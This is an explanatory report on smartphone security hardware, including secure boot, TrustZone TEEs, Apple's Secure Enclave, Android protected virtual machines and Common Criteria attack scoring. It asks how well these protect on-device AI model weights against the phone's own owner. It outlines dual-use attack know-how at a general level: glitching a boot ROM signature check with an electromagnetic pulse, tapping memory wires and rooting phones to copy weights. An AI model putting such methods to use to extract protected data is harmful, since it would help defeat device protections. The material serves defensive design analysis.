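# Phone security hardware and AI models: defending against malware versus against the device owner

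## What is a phone's root of trust, and how would it protect a model?

A smartphone runs programs from many sources on one processor, and most of them must not be able to access some of what the phone stores, such as payment credentials, fingerprint templates and storage encryption keys. Phone makers therefore build in security hardware that keeps a few secrets even from the operating system. Gunn, Asokan and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Platform Security for Mobile Devices*, trace this practice to phones of the early 2000s and expect nearly every smartphone and tablet to have such hardware.

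Protecting AI models is a possible new use for this hardware. A trained model consists of a structure and a set of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies both can run the model on any computer. A company (the vendor, from here on) that ships a model inside a phone so that it works offline also ships the weights to every buyer. To keep them secret, the vendor must hide them from the phone's owner, who holds the device lawfully, knows its passcode and can take it apart. But engineers designed most of this hardware to protect the owner from malicious programs and thieves.

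### Threat models and parties

A threat model states what a design protects, from whom, and which attacks it does and does not try to stop. Gunn and colleagues separate software adversaries, who control an app or the whole operating system, from hardware adversaries, who can physically tamper with the components. The right defence depends on who the adversary is and what they want. The operating system's ordinary separation between apps is enough to protect the user's address book from a rogue app. Protecting banking credentials from the same app justifies extra hardware, because the stakes are higher and an operating system is too large and complex to rely on alone. A subsidy lock, which ties a discounted phone to one mobile network, must resist the phone's own user, so it needs hardware that withstands physical attack.

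A secret model faces the same attacker as the subsidy lock but needs stronger protection. The lock needs only integrity, which means that nobody can alter a setting, whereas the model's weights need confidentiality, which means that nobody can read them at any moment, anywhere in the phone.

A vendor that makes neither chips nor phones depends on the chip maker and the phone maker for every protection its model gets. The chip maker designs the phone's main chip, which combines the processor with graphics, memory controllers and other parts, usually around processor designs from Arm. The phone maker buys the chip, adds its own software and keys, and signs later updates. Apple does both jobs. The other attackers have less access to the phone than its owner does. A malware author gets code onto the phone without touching it, and a thief typically has the phone without the passcode.

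### From power-on to Android

No later protection means much if an attacker can substitute the software that enforces it. Phones guard against this with secure boot, in which each piece of start-up software checks the next before running it. The root of trust is the smallest set of hardware and code that must be sound for everything else to hold. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020), a guide for system and software developers, sets out the usual sequence:

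1. The processor powers up and runs the boot ROM, a small program that the chip maker fixed in silicon at manufacture. Nobody can rewrite it, and no update can repair it.
2. The boot ROM loads a second-stage program from flash storage and checks its digital signature. The phone maker made that signature with a private key, and the phone verifies it with the matching public key. Permanent on-chip memory is expensive, so the chip stores only a short fingerprint (a hash) of the public key, which is enough to confirm that the key is genuine.
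3. The second stage sets up the phone's main memory, then loads and verifies the software for the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of the main processor that runs small security programs.
4. The second stage also verifies the ordinary firmware, which goes on to load Android or another operating system.

A bad signature on the second stage usually stops the phone from starting. Makers can be more lenient with a modified operating system and let it run while withholding some TEE services, such as playback of copy-protected video. A model vendor could similarly refuse to give the key to a phone with altered software.

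Arm (2008) tells designers to copy code into on-chip memory before verifying it, since an attacker could otherwise swap the code after it is checked but before it runs. Counters that only go up stop an attacker from reinstalling an old version that has a valid signature but a known flaw. Even a perfect chain of boot checks verifies only the code the phone loads at start-up, so it would not detect someone exploiting a flaw in Android an hour later.

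### Privilege levels and the boot ROM

Arm processors run code at four privilege levels, EL0 to EL3. Apps run at EL0, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, runs at EL1. EL2 is for a hypervisor, which lets several operating systems share one chip. EL3 is for the secure monitor, the firmware that switches the processor between ordinary and secure work. Software at a higher level can generally inspect and change software at lower levels, but not the reverse. A malicious app must therefore exploit one flaw to reach the kernel and another to reach the trusted execution environment (TEE) or the monitor.

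The boot ROM runs before any software is running at these levels. A processor with Arm's security features starts in its secure state, so that sensitive checks happen before ordinary software can change anything. An attacker who makes the boot ROM skip a single signature comparison can load their own second stage. That stage can load an altered monitor and an altered TEE, which can start an altered Android. None of this software needs to contain the original checks, and no earlier code exists that could catch the substitution. If the weakness is in the ROM itself, the phone maker cannot fix it on phones that customers already own.

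### A secret in every chip

The boot ROM is the same on every chip of a given type. To tell chips apart, the factory writes a random number into a small block of write-once memory on each one, often in the form of microscopic fuses. Gunn and colleagues call this number the hardware unique key and describe it as the base for the phone's other hardware-bound keys. Only code in the TEE may use it. In outline, each further key comes from a calculation

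K = F(S, purpose)

where S is the fused secret, "purpose" is a label such as "storage", and F is a one-way function, so that a leaked K does not give away S. Copy data encrypted under K to another phone and it is unreadable there, because that phone has a different S. For the user's own files the phone brings in the passcode as well.

Giving each chip its own secret also limits the damage from a successful attack. Arm points out that if all chips shared a key, breaking one device would expose every similar device. The type of memory that holds the secret also matters. A blown metal fuse leaves a gap that is visible under a microscope, while the newer antifuse, which works by breaking down an insulating layer inside a transistor, leaves nothing visible.

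Android apps use hardware-bound keys through a system service called Keystore. According to the Android documentation, a trusted app in the TEE handles the raw key, while the service on the Android side stores only an encrypted copy that it cannot decrypt. An app sends encrypted data to Keystore and receives the decrypted result. Malware that takes over the app can use the key for as long as the malware remains on the phone, but cannot extract the key. This helps a lot with a payment key but much less with a model, because Keystore returns the decrypted model to the app, where the malware can copy it.

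A boot ROM attack can also let an attacker use a key without reading it. In the example design in Arm's 2008 paper, a cryptographic engine on the chip holds the fused secret. Hostile code with secure privileges could use that engine to decrypt data without learning the secret, which is enough for an owner who only wants to extract the model on that one phone.

### Two worlds and a separate chip

Most phone TEEs use TrustZone, the Arm technology that divides a chip into two worlds. The normal world runs Android and its apps. The secure world runs the TEE, which is a small operating system and a set of trusted apps. The two worlds take turns on the same processor cores. When an Android app needs a trusted app, the kernel issues a special instruction that switches the processor to EL3, where the monitor saves the normal world's state, flips the bit that marks which world is active, and restores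 the secure world's state.

Every memory request carries the same kind of marker. A controller in front of the main memory holds a list of secure regions and blocks normal-world requests for them. Secure-world software can still read normal-world memory. Azeria Labs wrote in a 2020 introduction for security researchers that trusted apps have no protection from the TEE's own operating system, so compromising that system exposes all of them.

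Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026) calls the TEE "physically isolated", yet places it on the phone's main processor. Arm's paper uses a more exact phrase, "logical separation". TrustZone blocks requests but does not itself encrypt anything, so secure data can sit unencrypted in the same memory chip as a photo or a web page.

A secure element is a separate chip, or an isolated block, with its own processor, memory and storage, built to resist tampering like the chip in a bank card. Keystore can place keys in one under the name StrongBox. A separate security chip does not rely on the main processor's start-up code, so its secrets can survive an attack on the main boot ROM. Secure elements are slow and have little memory, so one could guard the key to a model but could not run the model. In 2008 Arm put smartcard processors at 5 to 20 megahertz, with very little memory. Those figures are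 old, but Google still presents StrongBox purely as a place to store keys and perform operations with them.

Android's protected virtual machines offer more room. A hypervisor at EL2 shields a small but complete operating system from Android, even if an attacker has taken over Android. This separation also depends on software that the boot chain loaded.

### Following one encrypted model

Arm's paper works through the example of copy-protected video, in which a device key unlocks a licence, the licence contains a content key, and the content key unlocks the film. A vendor could protect a model in the same way, by encrypting its weights under a model key and then encrypting the model key separately for each phone.

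Before sending anything, the vendor's server can ask for attestation, a certificate signed inside the phone's secure hardware. It shows that a newly made key is stored in that hardware and whether the phone started with approved software. The table combines these pieces into one plausible route, though actual products would differ in detail.

| Step | What is in plaintext or usable | Who could read or use it |
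|---|---|---|
| Vendor's server | Weights and model key | The vendor's staff, or an intruder on the server |
| Download | Nothing | Anyone on the network can copy the encrypted file, but not open it |
| Storage in flash | Nothing | The owner can copy the encrypted file, but not open it |
| Release of the key | Model key, inside the TEE | Whoever controls the TEE can read it; whoever controls the requesting app can use it |
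| Decryption | Model key, and weights piece by piece | Whoever controls the TEE, or the memory that receives the output |
| Loading, normal world | All the weights, in main memory | The app, the kernel, the TEE, and anyone who controls one of them or reads the memory chip |
| Loading, secure world | All the weights, in main memory | The TEE's operating system, the monitor, and anyone who controls one of them or reads the memory chip |
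| Computation | Weights in memory and in the arithmetic units | The same parties, plus any accelerator with access to that memory |
| Answer on the screen | The answer only | The user |

The scheme protects the model well until the phone releases the key, because an owner who copies the files gets only ciphertext. After that, protection depends on where the vendor decrypts the model.

Running the model in the normal world is easier, and it is often the only option for an outside vendor. Phone makers tend to restrict who may install trusted apps because, as Gunn and colleagues explain, each addition to the TEE raises the risk of a flaw that compromises the rest. But in the normal world the weights are in an app's memory, where anyone who controls the kernel can copy them. Attestation lets the server refuse to send the key to an owner who has installed a modified Android, but it does not help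 against one who starts approved software and then exploits a flaw. The video design has the same weakness because it hands the decrypted film to a media player, and the only remedies Arm lists for theft at that point are integrity monitoring and antivirus software.

Decrypting the model in the secure world prevents an attacker from reaching it through the kernel, but space there is limited. Arm says secure on-chip memory is typically a couple of hundred kilobytes. A model with one billion weights, stored at four bits each, needs 500 megabytes, roughly two thousand times as much. Research systems that run models inside a TEE have to work around this limit. Most of the weights would have to be stored in off-chip main memory, protected by TrustZone's access controls. Arm warns that an attacker can read or modify off-chip memory more easily than on-chip memory.

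A phone can store a model's weights encrypted, but it must decrypt them wherever it computes with them. To produce an answer, each layer of the model multiplies weights by numbers that represent the user's input, and ordinary arithmetic units need the true values to do this. Cryptographers have schemes for computing on encrypted numbers, but phone processors do not run models that way. If a graphics processor or other accelerator does the computation, it also needs access to the decrypted weights, and the phone must keep normal-world software from directing the accelerator while it holds them.

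A chip can encrypt data on its way out to memory and decrypt it on the way back in. Intel's SGX, a TEE design for PCs and servers, does this for its protected programs. In Arm's designs, this encryption comes with the Realm Management Extension, a newer architecture that adds further worlds to TrustZone's two. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2021), in the volume on that extension, lists encryption of external memory as a baseline requirement, with a separate key or equivalent variation for each world. An owner who taps the wires to the memory chip of such a phone would see only ciphertext, but one who controls the code inside the right world would still see plaintext, because the hardware decrypts every read that this code makes. A later addition to the architecture partly addresses this by reserving memory that trusted accelerators can use and that no software on the main processor can read.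 Arm's example is decrypted video, but model weights would fit equally well.

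## Whom were these protections designed to stop?

The designers of phone security hardware planned for attacks by the phone's owner, but they assumed an owner with little skill and cheap tools. Arm set out this view in its TrustZone paper, first released in December 2008 and revised in April 2009. More recent documents from Google, Apple and firmware developers are mostly consistent with it. Google and Apple claim resistance to laboratory attacks only for small secrets, such as keys and fingerprint data.

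### Hack, shack and lab

Arm assumes that anyone with enough time and money can break any design. Designers should therefore set a target such as "attack A on asset B should take at least Y days and Z dollars", rather than ask for security that is impossible to bypass. The defence succeeds if attackers give up or move on to something easier. For instance, the lock on a subsidised phone is strong enough if breaking it costs more than the discount.

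Arm sorts attacks into three classes. One, the hack attack, uses only software. The attacker gets a virus or other malicious program onto the phone, often because the user approves the installation without realising what the program does.

In a shack attack, named after the Radio Shack chain of electronics shops, the attacker also has physical access to the device and cheap equipment. They can connect to debug ports, listen to the wires between chips with a logic probe, force a pin to a high or low voltage, rewrite a memory chip or replace a component, but they cannot get inside a chip's package.

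An attacker with a lab does not face that limit. They can use electron microscopes, lasers and microscopic probes to work out a chip's design transistor by transistor, disturb the chip while it runs, or calculate its keys from its power use and electromagnetic emissions.

Arm says that TrustZone, combined with secure boot and controls on debugging, allows "some form of countermeasure" against many hack and shack attacks. TrustZone is not designed to stop lab attacks. For those, Arm suggests adding a smartcard chip if the asset being protected is worth the expense, and otherwise making the attack uneconomic, for example by giving each phone its own secret.

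Arm classes listening to the wires between chips as a shack attack, which is cheap to carry out. This attack would expose a model, because the model's weights travel over those wires whenever the processor reads them from main memory. TrustZone does not encrypt that traffic, and the on-chip memory where Arm would keep sensitive data is far too small for a model.

### Four kinds of attacker

Arm also lists who might carry out these attacks. A remote attacker spreads malware and never touches the target phone, but may have a similar one to practise on. Security specialists, including criminal gangs, researchers and hobbyists, can carry out lab attacks. A trusted developer is an insider with access to the design. Arm points out that bribing an insider is usually cheaper and faster than reverse engineering silicon, and the same could be true of bribing a vendor's employees who have access to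 the model's weights.

The last attacker on the list is the device owner, who typically wants services or content without paying. Arm describes owners as motivated but not technically competent. An expert develops and publishes the attack, and the owner follows the instructions. Owners who try this often infect their own phones, because the sites that offer the attack tools also distribute malware.

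The expert's work reaches the owner through a class break, an attack that people can repeat cheaply on every device of the same type. Suppose the research costs D and applying the result costs c per phone. Breaking n phones then costs

D/n + c

per phone. With enough phones D hardly matters, even if it paid for time on an electron microscope. Arm's examples include the attacks that removed the software restrictions on games consoles and the copy protection on DVDs. An unskilled owner can therefore benefit from a lab attack without having a lab.

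Giving every phone a separate secret makes it harder for one attack to compromise a whole class of phones, but it does not protect a phone that the attacker has taken apart. Arm accepts that such attackers "have the secret for the device that they already own". A film service can tolerate that loss more easily than a vendor whose model weights are identical on every phone.

### Early locks against owners

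Several of Arm's own examples of phone hardware security are meant to resist the phone's owner. For example, the subsidy lock, which Arm calls SIMLock, protects the network operator's money from the customer who lawfully holds the phone.

The IMEI, a 15-digit number that identifies each handset, is a less clear case. Networks use it to refuse service to stolen phones, so the main adversary is a thief. But whoever alters the number has the phone in hand and, like an owner, can work on it for as long as they like.

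According to Arm, anyone could bypass both protections on many handsets of the time with a USB cable and a reprogramming tool on a desktop computer. Other industries had similar trouble with their customers. People fitted modified chips to television set-top boxes, and car owners rolled back odometers to sell their cars for more.

Arm discusses the device owner most fully in a worked example about the Gadget2008, an imaginary phone that plays copy-protected films. Arm names the owner as the primary attacker for this use. The phone must withstand hostile software because most attacks on copy protection for desktop computers used only software. Arm also tells designers to consider simple hardware attacks, such as reprogramming, because the user has physical access to the phone.

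Some parts of the design make sense only if the owner is the adversary. Suppose someone buys the right to play a film three times. They copy the phone's storage before watching it and restore the copy afterwards, so the phone again records three unused plays. Encryption does not prevent this, because the phone encrypted the old record correctly too. Arm therefore adds a counter that only goes up and stores the counter's value with the record, so that the phone can detect an old copy. A secure clock that Android cannot change stops the owner from extending a rental by setting back the date.

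The Gadget2008 also handles payments, which Arm protects better than films. Arm puts the payment software, and the small operating system that separates it from other secure services, in 96 kilobytes of on-chip memory. It puts the copy-protection software in off-chip memory behind TrustZone's access controls. Off-chip memory is easier to tap, even though the main attacker of copy protection can open the phone. Arm explains that payment systems normally have much stricter requirements, and that enough on-chip memory for a full copy-protection scheme would cost too much.

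For payments, Arm could also rely on the owner's self-interest. The Gadget2008 lacks the tamper resistance of a certified card terminal, but Arm considers it unlikely that users would modify their own phones to steal their own passcodes. A model vendor cannot rely on the phone owner's self-interest, because the owner loses nothing when the model's weights leak.

Arm accepts that someone could recover the Gadget2008's built-in secret by dismantling the chip, but judges this too expensive given the value of what the phone holds. Arm was considering films and purchases on a single phone, so a vendor with a more valuable AI model would have to reassess whether the attack is too expensive to be worthwhile.

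The designers did consider owners, but mainly as people who would follow a published recipe to get free films or change networks. They planned for software attacks and cheap hardware tools, but not for expensive physical attacks. The TEE is still used for copy protection, which Google lists in 2026 alongside passcode checks and fingerprint matching. Google says the normal world handles protected content only in encrypted form. That is stricter than the Gadget2008, which gave the decrypted film to a media player in the normal world.

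### What current firmware has to withstand

Trusted Firmware-A's *Generic Threat Model* draws a similar line between cheap tools and laboratories. Trusted Firmware-A is open-source code for the boot ROM, the second start-up stage and the secure monitor on Arm processors. The threat model defines attackers by what they can access, so a thief and an owner with the same equipment count as the same attacker.

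The developers plan for hostile code in both the normal world and the secure world. They also plan for physical attackers who use the chip's debug signals or use "common hardware" to reach the external wiring, including the connection to flash storage. They exclude anyone who rewires a chip with a focused ion beam or opens its package with chemicals. They also exclude power analysis, which leaves the chip intact and recovers keys from small variations in its power use.

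Each threat gets a score from 1 to 5 for impact and another for likelihood, on the assumption that nobody has yet applied a countermeasure. Multiplying the two gives the overall risk. These are three of the scores for phones:

| Threat | Impact | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug port left open without authentication | 4 | 5 | 20 (critical) |
| Programming errors that let an attacker corrupt memory | 5 | 3 | 15 (high) |
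| Sensitive information in the firmware's logs | 2 | 4 | 8 (medium) |

Trusted Firmware-A's developers therefore rank an open debug port above memory corruption on phones, but mark the debug threat as not applicable to servers. Phone makers can address the threat by disabling the port or requiring authentication before the phone goes on sale. The developers cannot do this in their shared code, so whether an owner can get in with a debug cable may depend on who made the phone.

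The threat model also assumes that all the developers' firmware runs from ROM or on-chip memory, so an attacker who taps the off-chip memory does not threaten the firmware. Large models cannot fit there, so someone could copy a model's weights from off-chip memory while the firmware works as intended. Chips with the Realm Management Extension have a separate threat model.

### Android's balance between users and developers

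Android's designers also have to decide what users may do to the apps on their own phones. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's approach. Its December 2020 revision covers Android 11.

The threat list includes malicious apps, hostile networks, files that exploit flaws in media software, and several kinds of physical access. The most capable physical attacker is a nation state with a powered-off phone, and another is a thief with a locked one. The entry closest to an attack by the owner involves a different person using the unlocked phone, such as an abusive partner or a border official. No entry describes an owner who attacks an app on their own phone.

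A phone that can resist a nation state can't necessarily resist its owner, because a powered-off phone protects the user's files partly with the passcode, which the owner knows.

Android gives developers some protection from users. The first of the five rules in Android's security model is multi-party consent, which requires that the user, the developer and the platform all agree to an action. Each app controls its own memory and the files in its private directory. Nobody can attach a debugger to an app unless its developer allows it. Mayrhofer and colleagues acknowledge that users appear to have less power under this rule than on a traditional operating system, but argue that users benefit because a malicious app cannot trick them into handing over another app's data.

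These rules give a model vendor more protection if the app downloads the weights after installation than if they come in the installation package. Mayrhofer and colleagues treat all fixed code and data in the package as public, reasoning that a developer who publishes something consents to others having access to it. Android protects this material from alteration but doesn't try to keep it secret, so a vendor who includes the weights there has no claim to confidentiality. If the app downloads them later into its private directory, the developer has a say in who can access them, as long as Android is enforcing the rules.

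An owner can stop Android from enforcing these protections by rooting the phone, which means changing the system so that some programs run outside its usual restrictions. Mayrhofer and colleagues exclude rooted phones from their security model because such phones no longer meet Android's compatibility requirements. Yet many phones, including Google's Pixels, let the owner unlock the start-up software and install a modified Android.

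Unlocking the bootloader erases the phone's data, so a thief cannot read the owner's files by unlocking it. The erasure would also delete a model in private storage, but the owner could then download the model again onto the modified phone. Mayrhofer and colleagues note that developers can use verified boot and attestation to decide whether to consent, so a vendor could refuse that second download.

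### Apple's Secure Enclave

In its guide to platform security, Apple (2026) says its "ultimate goal" is to keep personal information safe. Its encryption protects user data if someone loses the device or if an unauthorised person or program tries to use or change the data.

Some of Apple's measures still restrict owners. Secure boot allows only Apple's operating system to load, so iPhone owners have no official way to install a modified one, whereas Pixel owners do. Model vendors benefit from this restriction, although Apple describes it as protection against tampering and does not mention vendors' secrets.

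The Secure Enclave is an isolated processor on Apple's main chip, with its own boot ROM. In Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, the company states its purpose as keeping sensitive user data secure even when an attacker has compromised the main processor's kernel. That is a software threat, but the Enclave also has defences against physical attacks:

- It encrypts its region of main memory with a key that it generates at each start-up, and it detects changes to the contents.
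- Its encryption engine has had countermeasures against advanced power analysis since the A9 chip.
- Monitoring circuits check the voltage and clock speed. If either leaves the safe range, the Enclave's clocks stop until the chip restarts.
- Since the A12 chip, it has worked with a separate storage component that can detect physical tampering. In the second generation of this component, too many wrong passcodes, ten on an iPhone, cause it to erase the protected data.

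The Secure Enclave's defences go further than TrustZone alone, and they address power analysis, which Trusted Firmware-A's developers exclude from their threat model. But the limit on passcode attempts doesn't stop an owner who knows the passcode. The other defences work against any attacker, but they protect the Enclave's own memory and keys, and an ordinary app keeps its model elsewhere.

The Enclave can use an AI accelerator. Face ID uses what Apple calls the Secure Neural Engine to turn images of a face into a mathematical representation. This engine was part of the Enclave in early versions, but since the A14 chip it has been a secure mode of the phone's main neural accelerator. A hardware controller switches the accelerator between ordinary and secure tasks and clears its state each time, and the secure tasks have their own encrypted memory. Apple has therefore already built much of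 what a protected model would need into a mass-market phone. Apple says the aim is to secure the user's face and fingerprint data, and does not mention keeping a model secret.

Google makes a similar claim about physical attacks for StrongBox, the Android option that stores keys in a separate security chip. It says StrongBox mitigates power analysis, invasive attacks and cold boot attacks, which recover data that lingers in memory after a phone loses power. Like Apple's protection, StrongBox covers keys rather than a whole model. Certification schemes score claims of resistance to physical attack.

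### Protected virtual machines: users' data or vendors' models?

A protected virtual machine has more room for a model than a secure element or a typical TEE, so Google's reasons for building it matter here. Android's *Why AVF?*, which introduces the Android Virtualization Framework behind these machines, starts with the growing amount of personal data on phones and malicious actors' growing investment in exploiting flaws. Android's Linux kernel has over 20 million lines of code, too many to make safe throughout. Google also says each service added to TrustZone's secure world brings risk.

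Patil and Ang (2023), in *Virtual Machine as a core Android Primitive*, report that the hypervisor isolating Android's virtual machines has roughly a fiftieth as much code as the Linux kernel. They suggest copy protection as one use, but the advantage they cite is easier updates across different phones.

Vendors' secrets were nevertheless among Google's early reasons for the project. *Android Virtualization Framework* (Constantinescu and Brazdil, 2022), a presentation by the project's product manager and technical lead, lists intellectual property among the uses that need more isolation, with the examples "DRM, Machine Learning and IP protection" (DRM is copy protection). The other uses on the slide mostly concern the user, including personal, medical and biometric information. The emphasis was similar by 2026, when Google's security paper justified protected machines mainly by the need to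 protect users' and companies' data and mentioned "proprietary app logic" once. Its AI example is processing very personal data on the phone.

Google does use the technology to hide a model of its own. In Android's *Use cases*, it describes Play Protect live threat detection, which runs AI classifiers on the phone to detect abuse. Google puts the classifiers in a protected virtual machine to prevent reverse engineering and manipulation, "even on rooted devices". The process has four main steps:

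1. The phone starts the virtual machine and obtains a public key from it. Only the virtual machine has the matching private key.
2. The phone sends the public key to Google's server with an attestation.
3. The server checks the attestation, encrypts the detection material with the public key and sends it back.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the material and uses it without exposing it to Android.

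This is close to what an outside vendor would want. Google refers only to "attackers", but the person who roots a phone is often its owner. A malware author, for example, could buy a phone, root it and study the classifiers to learn how to evade the detector.

Constantinescu and Brazdil describe another obstacle for an owner who modifies the software. Each protected machine has a secret, which the phone calculates roughly as

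VM secret = F(device secret, software measurements)

The measurements are fingerprints of all the code that determines how the virtual machine behaves, including the start-up software, the hypervisor and the application. If the owner replaces the hypervisor with one that leaks memory, the measurements change and so does the secret. The altered system then cannot decrypt what the original stored.

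These protections work against software. Android's documentation calls a protected machine a "software-secure enclave", and Google's description of the Play Protect system does not cover an owner who taps the memory chip. Arm had already warned in its TrustZone paper that a hypervisor leaves debug ports unprotected, and that graphics processors and other components with direct access to memory can bypass the hypervisor. Google's hypervisor uses extra hardware to restrict such components, though Constantinescu and Brazdil reported only "some" support for this in 2022.

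An outside vendor may also need help to use the technology. In 2023 Patil and Ang offered it only to platform developers and to developers of privileged apps, which ordinary app-store apps are not. Phone makers can build on it themselves. OPPO, for example, uses it for an "AI private computing space", whose first application helps apps detect illicit activity.

The table compares the documents' positions on four attackers. "In scope" means the designers say they plan for an attack, not that every phone withstands it.

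| Design | Malware | Thief | Owner with software or cheap hardware tools | Owner with a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustZone (Arm) | In scope | In scope for software and simple hardware attacks | In scope; the main attacker on copy protection | Out of scope; Arm advises making the attack uneconomic |
| Start-up firmware (Trusted Firmware-A) | In scope | In scope with common hardware | In scope with common hardware | Chip modification and power analysis out of scope |
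| Android 11 (Mayrhofer and colleagues) | In scope | In scope, up to nation states | Not on the threat list; rooted phones excluded | Not on the threat list |
| Secure Enclave (Apple) | In scope, even with a compromised kernel | In scope | Not part of the stated purpose, though secure boot blocks modified systems | Not part of the stated purpose, though some physical defences apply to anyone |
| Protected virtual machines (Android) | In scope, even with a compromised kernel | Left mainly to storage encryption | Rooted phones in scope for Play Protect; hardware tools not discussed | Not discussed |

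## How strong an attack must certified phone hardware withstand?

Makers list the attacks they plan for in their documents, but rarely state how much effort an attack should take. Certification measures that effort in points. A laboratory attacks the product, scores each working attack by the time, skill and equipment it needs, and compares the score with a threshold. A certified TEE must typically withstand attacks that score below 21 points, and the strongest secure elements must withstand those below 31. An attack that takes specialists three months to develop can score below both thresholds.

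### How a laboratory scores an attack

Most of these certificates follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, and carry two easily confused grades. The evaluation assurance level, from EAL 1 to EAL 7, describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product's design, documents and development process. The vulnerability grade, whose code begins with AVA, sets how strong an attacker the product must resist. A plus sign after the EAL means the product also meets some requirement above that level, often a higher vulnerability grade.

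Attack potential is the points score behind the vulnerability grade. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the scoring rules for smart cards and similar chips, including secure elements, in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Evaluators score every attack twice, once for identification and once for exploitation. Identification is the work of finding the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another unit. Under the rules, evaluators assume that a different person does this by following a script. In the table, the first number is for identification and the second is for exploitation.

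| Factor | Points (identification / exploitation) |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0/0; under a non-disclosure agreement 2/2; limited to certain teams 4/3; closely guarded 6/5 |
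| Access (units needed) | Under 10 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke types 7/8 |

An attacker counts as proficient if they can follow a detailed procedure on an off-the-shelf test bench, and as an expert if they can devise new attacks or adapt difficult ones. A tool is standard if its purchase price is up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that. These thresholds do not measure the cost of the whole attack. Evaluators can also add points if they used test units with some protections switched off.

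The sum of both columns places the product in a band:

| Points for the easiest working attack | The product resists attackers with | Vulnerability grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 and above | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

A chip with a known attack rated at 26 points resists attackers with moderate attack potential but not those with high attack potential. It can hold an AVA_VAN.4 certificate even though the attack works.

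The rules cover attacks by a phone's owner quite well. ENISA assumes that attackers have bought or otherwise obtained the product and can study it without a time limit. The score is the same whether the attacker is a thief or the owner.

The score is less suited to attacks that spread to many phones. In a class break, the research effort per phone shrinks as more phones are compromised, but the points system adds the points for identification and exploitation in full no matter how many people repeat the attack.

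Evaluators can also rule an attack "not practical", which counts as a high rating, if it takes too long to be useful. ENISA gives the example of a card that holds only its own keys. The issuer can block that card within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week to extract the keys is useless. If the card holds keys for the whole system, an attack that takes a year may still be useful. A model is more like the card with system-wide keys, because a vendor cannot block weights that someone has already copied.

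### What a certified TEE must withstand

GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes specifications for secure chips and TEEs, publishes the main security requirements for TEEs in a protection profile, a standard list of threats and requirements for one type of product. GlobalPlatform's *TEE Protection Profile* (2014) was version 1.2. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, certified that version in January 2015 and accepted version 1.2.1 in December 2016. ANSSI (2020) classed the changes in version 1.3 as minor. They included new names for the profile's own levels of attack potential and better descriptions of software attacks in Annex A. GlobalPlatform's *Certificate of Security Evaluation* (2024), for a TEE from the chip designer T-Head, uses version 1.3.

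The profile requires EAL 2 with AVA_TEE.2, a vulnerability grade written for TEEs, and has its own scoring grid. Chavers (2017), in *GlobalPlatform Common Criteria Protection Profile*, states that a TEE must resist attacks that score below 21 points for identification and exploitation combined. On the smart-card scale, 21 is the bottom of the enhanced-basic band, but points on the two grids may not be equivalent. GlobalPlatform has since moved closer to the smart-card rules, which O’Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, names as the method for rating attacks.

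The profile's assets include the TEE's firmware, its random number generator, the root secret for its storage, and the code, data and keys of trusted apps. One threat it covers is an attacker who recovers the contents of memory while the TEE is running, so it requires the TEE to keep trusted apps' data confidential in memory. If a trusted app loaded a model, the weights would be part of that data, and the certificate would have some relevance to their security, but not to the security of weights that an Android app holds in the normal world.

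Chavers also lists physical threats: analysis of power use and electromagnetic emissions, capture of data on the wiring between chips, and fault injection (disturbing a running chip to cause an error the attacker can use). The profile's intended uses include content protection, and GlobalPlatform was working with Hollywood studios. Since the owner is the main attacker on copy protection, the profile has to cover attackers who hold the phone. But it requires the TEE to withstand only a modest level of effort from them, and it describes TEE storage as less tamper-resistant than a secure element.

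A TEE evaluation takes about 100 days, a third for analysis and the rest for testing, and the laboratory gets the source code. Some developers go beyond the minimum, such as TrustKernel (2025), which announced an EAL4+ certificate for a TEE operating system with more than a billion commercial deployments. EAL4 requires a closer examination of the design than EAL2 and normally includes AVA_VAN.3, which is two grades below the top grade for secure elements.

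### The higher bar for secure elements

The draft European standard *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (iTeh Standards, 2026) sets the vulnerability grade at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 and describes the attackers as having significant resources and skills.

Qualcomm, which makes the main chip in many Android phones, has certificates at both ends of the range. Sec-certs' database of Common Criteria certificates (*Comparing certificates*) lists the company's TEE for the Snapdragon 865 phone chip at EAL2+ with AVA_TEE.2, and its SPU250, a separate security processor, at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5. It also lists an Infineon security chip at EAL6+ with AVA_VAN.5. The Infineon chip's higher EAL reflects a more rigorous examination of its design, but it and the SPU250 must both resist attackers with high attack potential.

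Suppose an attack needs specialised tools, and a proficient person can repeat it in under an hour. Its score would rise by four points if both phases required bespoke tools, by two more if only an expert could repeat the attack, and by another four if each repetition took several days. Together, these changes add ten points, which is the difference between the 21-point and 31-point thresholds. All three would affect an owner who only wants to follow published instructions.

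For an AI model, the higher attack-resistance requirement would apply at most to the decryption key, because the phone has to decrypt and run the weights outside the secure element.

### A worked score

Suppose specialists spend about three months developing an electromagnetic attack on a phone's main chip, an effort similar to one researchers have reported. They hold a small coil over the chip and send a pulse through the coil just as the boot ROM checks a signature. Once they know the position and timing, they can repeat the attack in minutes. The illustrative score below uses ENISA's tables, with assumed entries for skill, knowledge and number of phones.

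| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | About three months: 5 | Under an hour: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Fewer than 10 phones: 0 | Fewer than 10 phones: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 13 | 6 |

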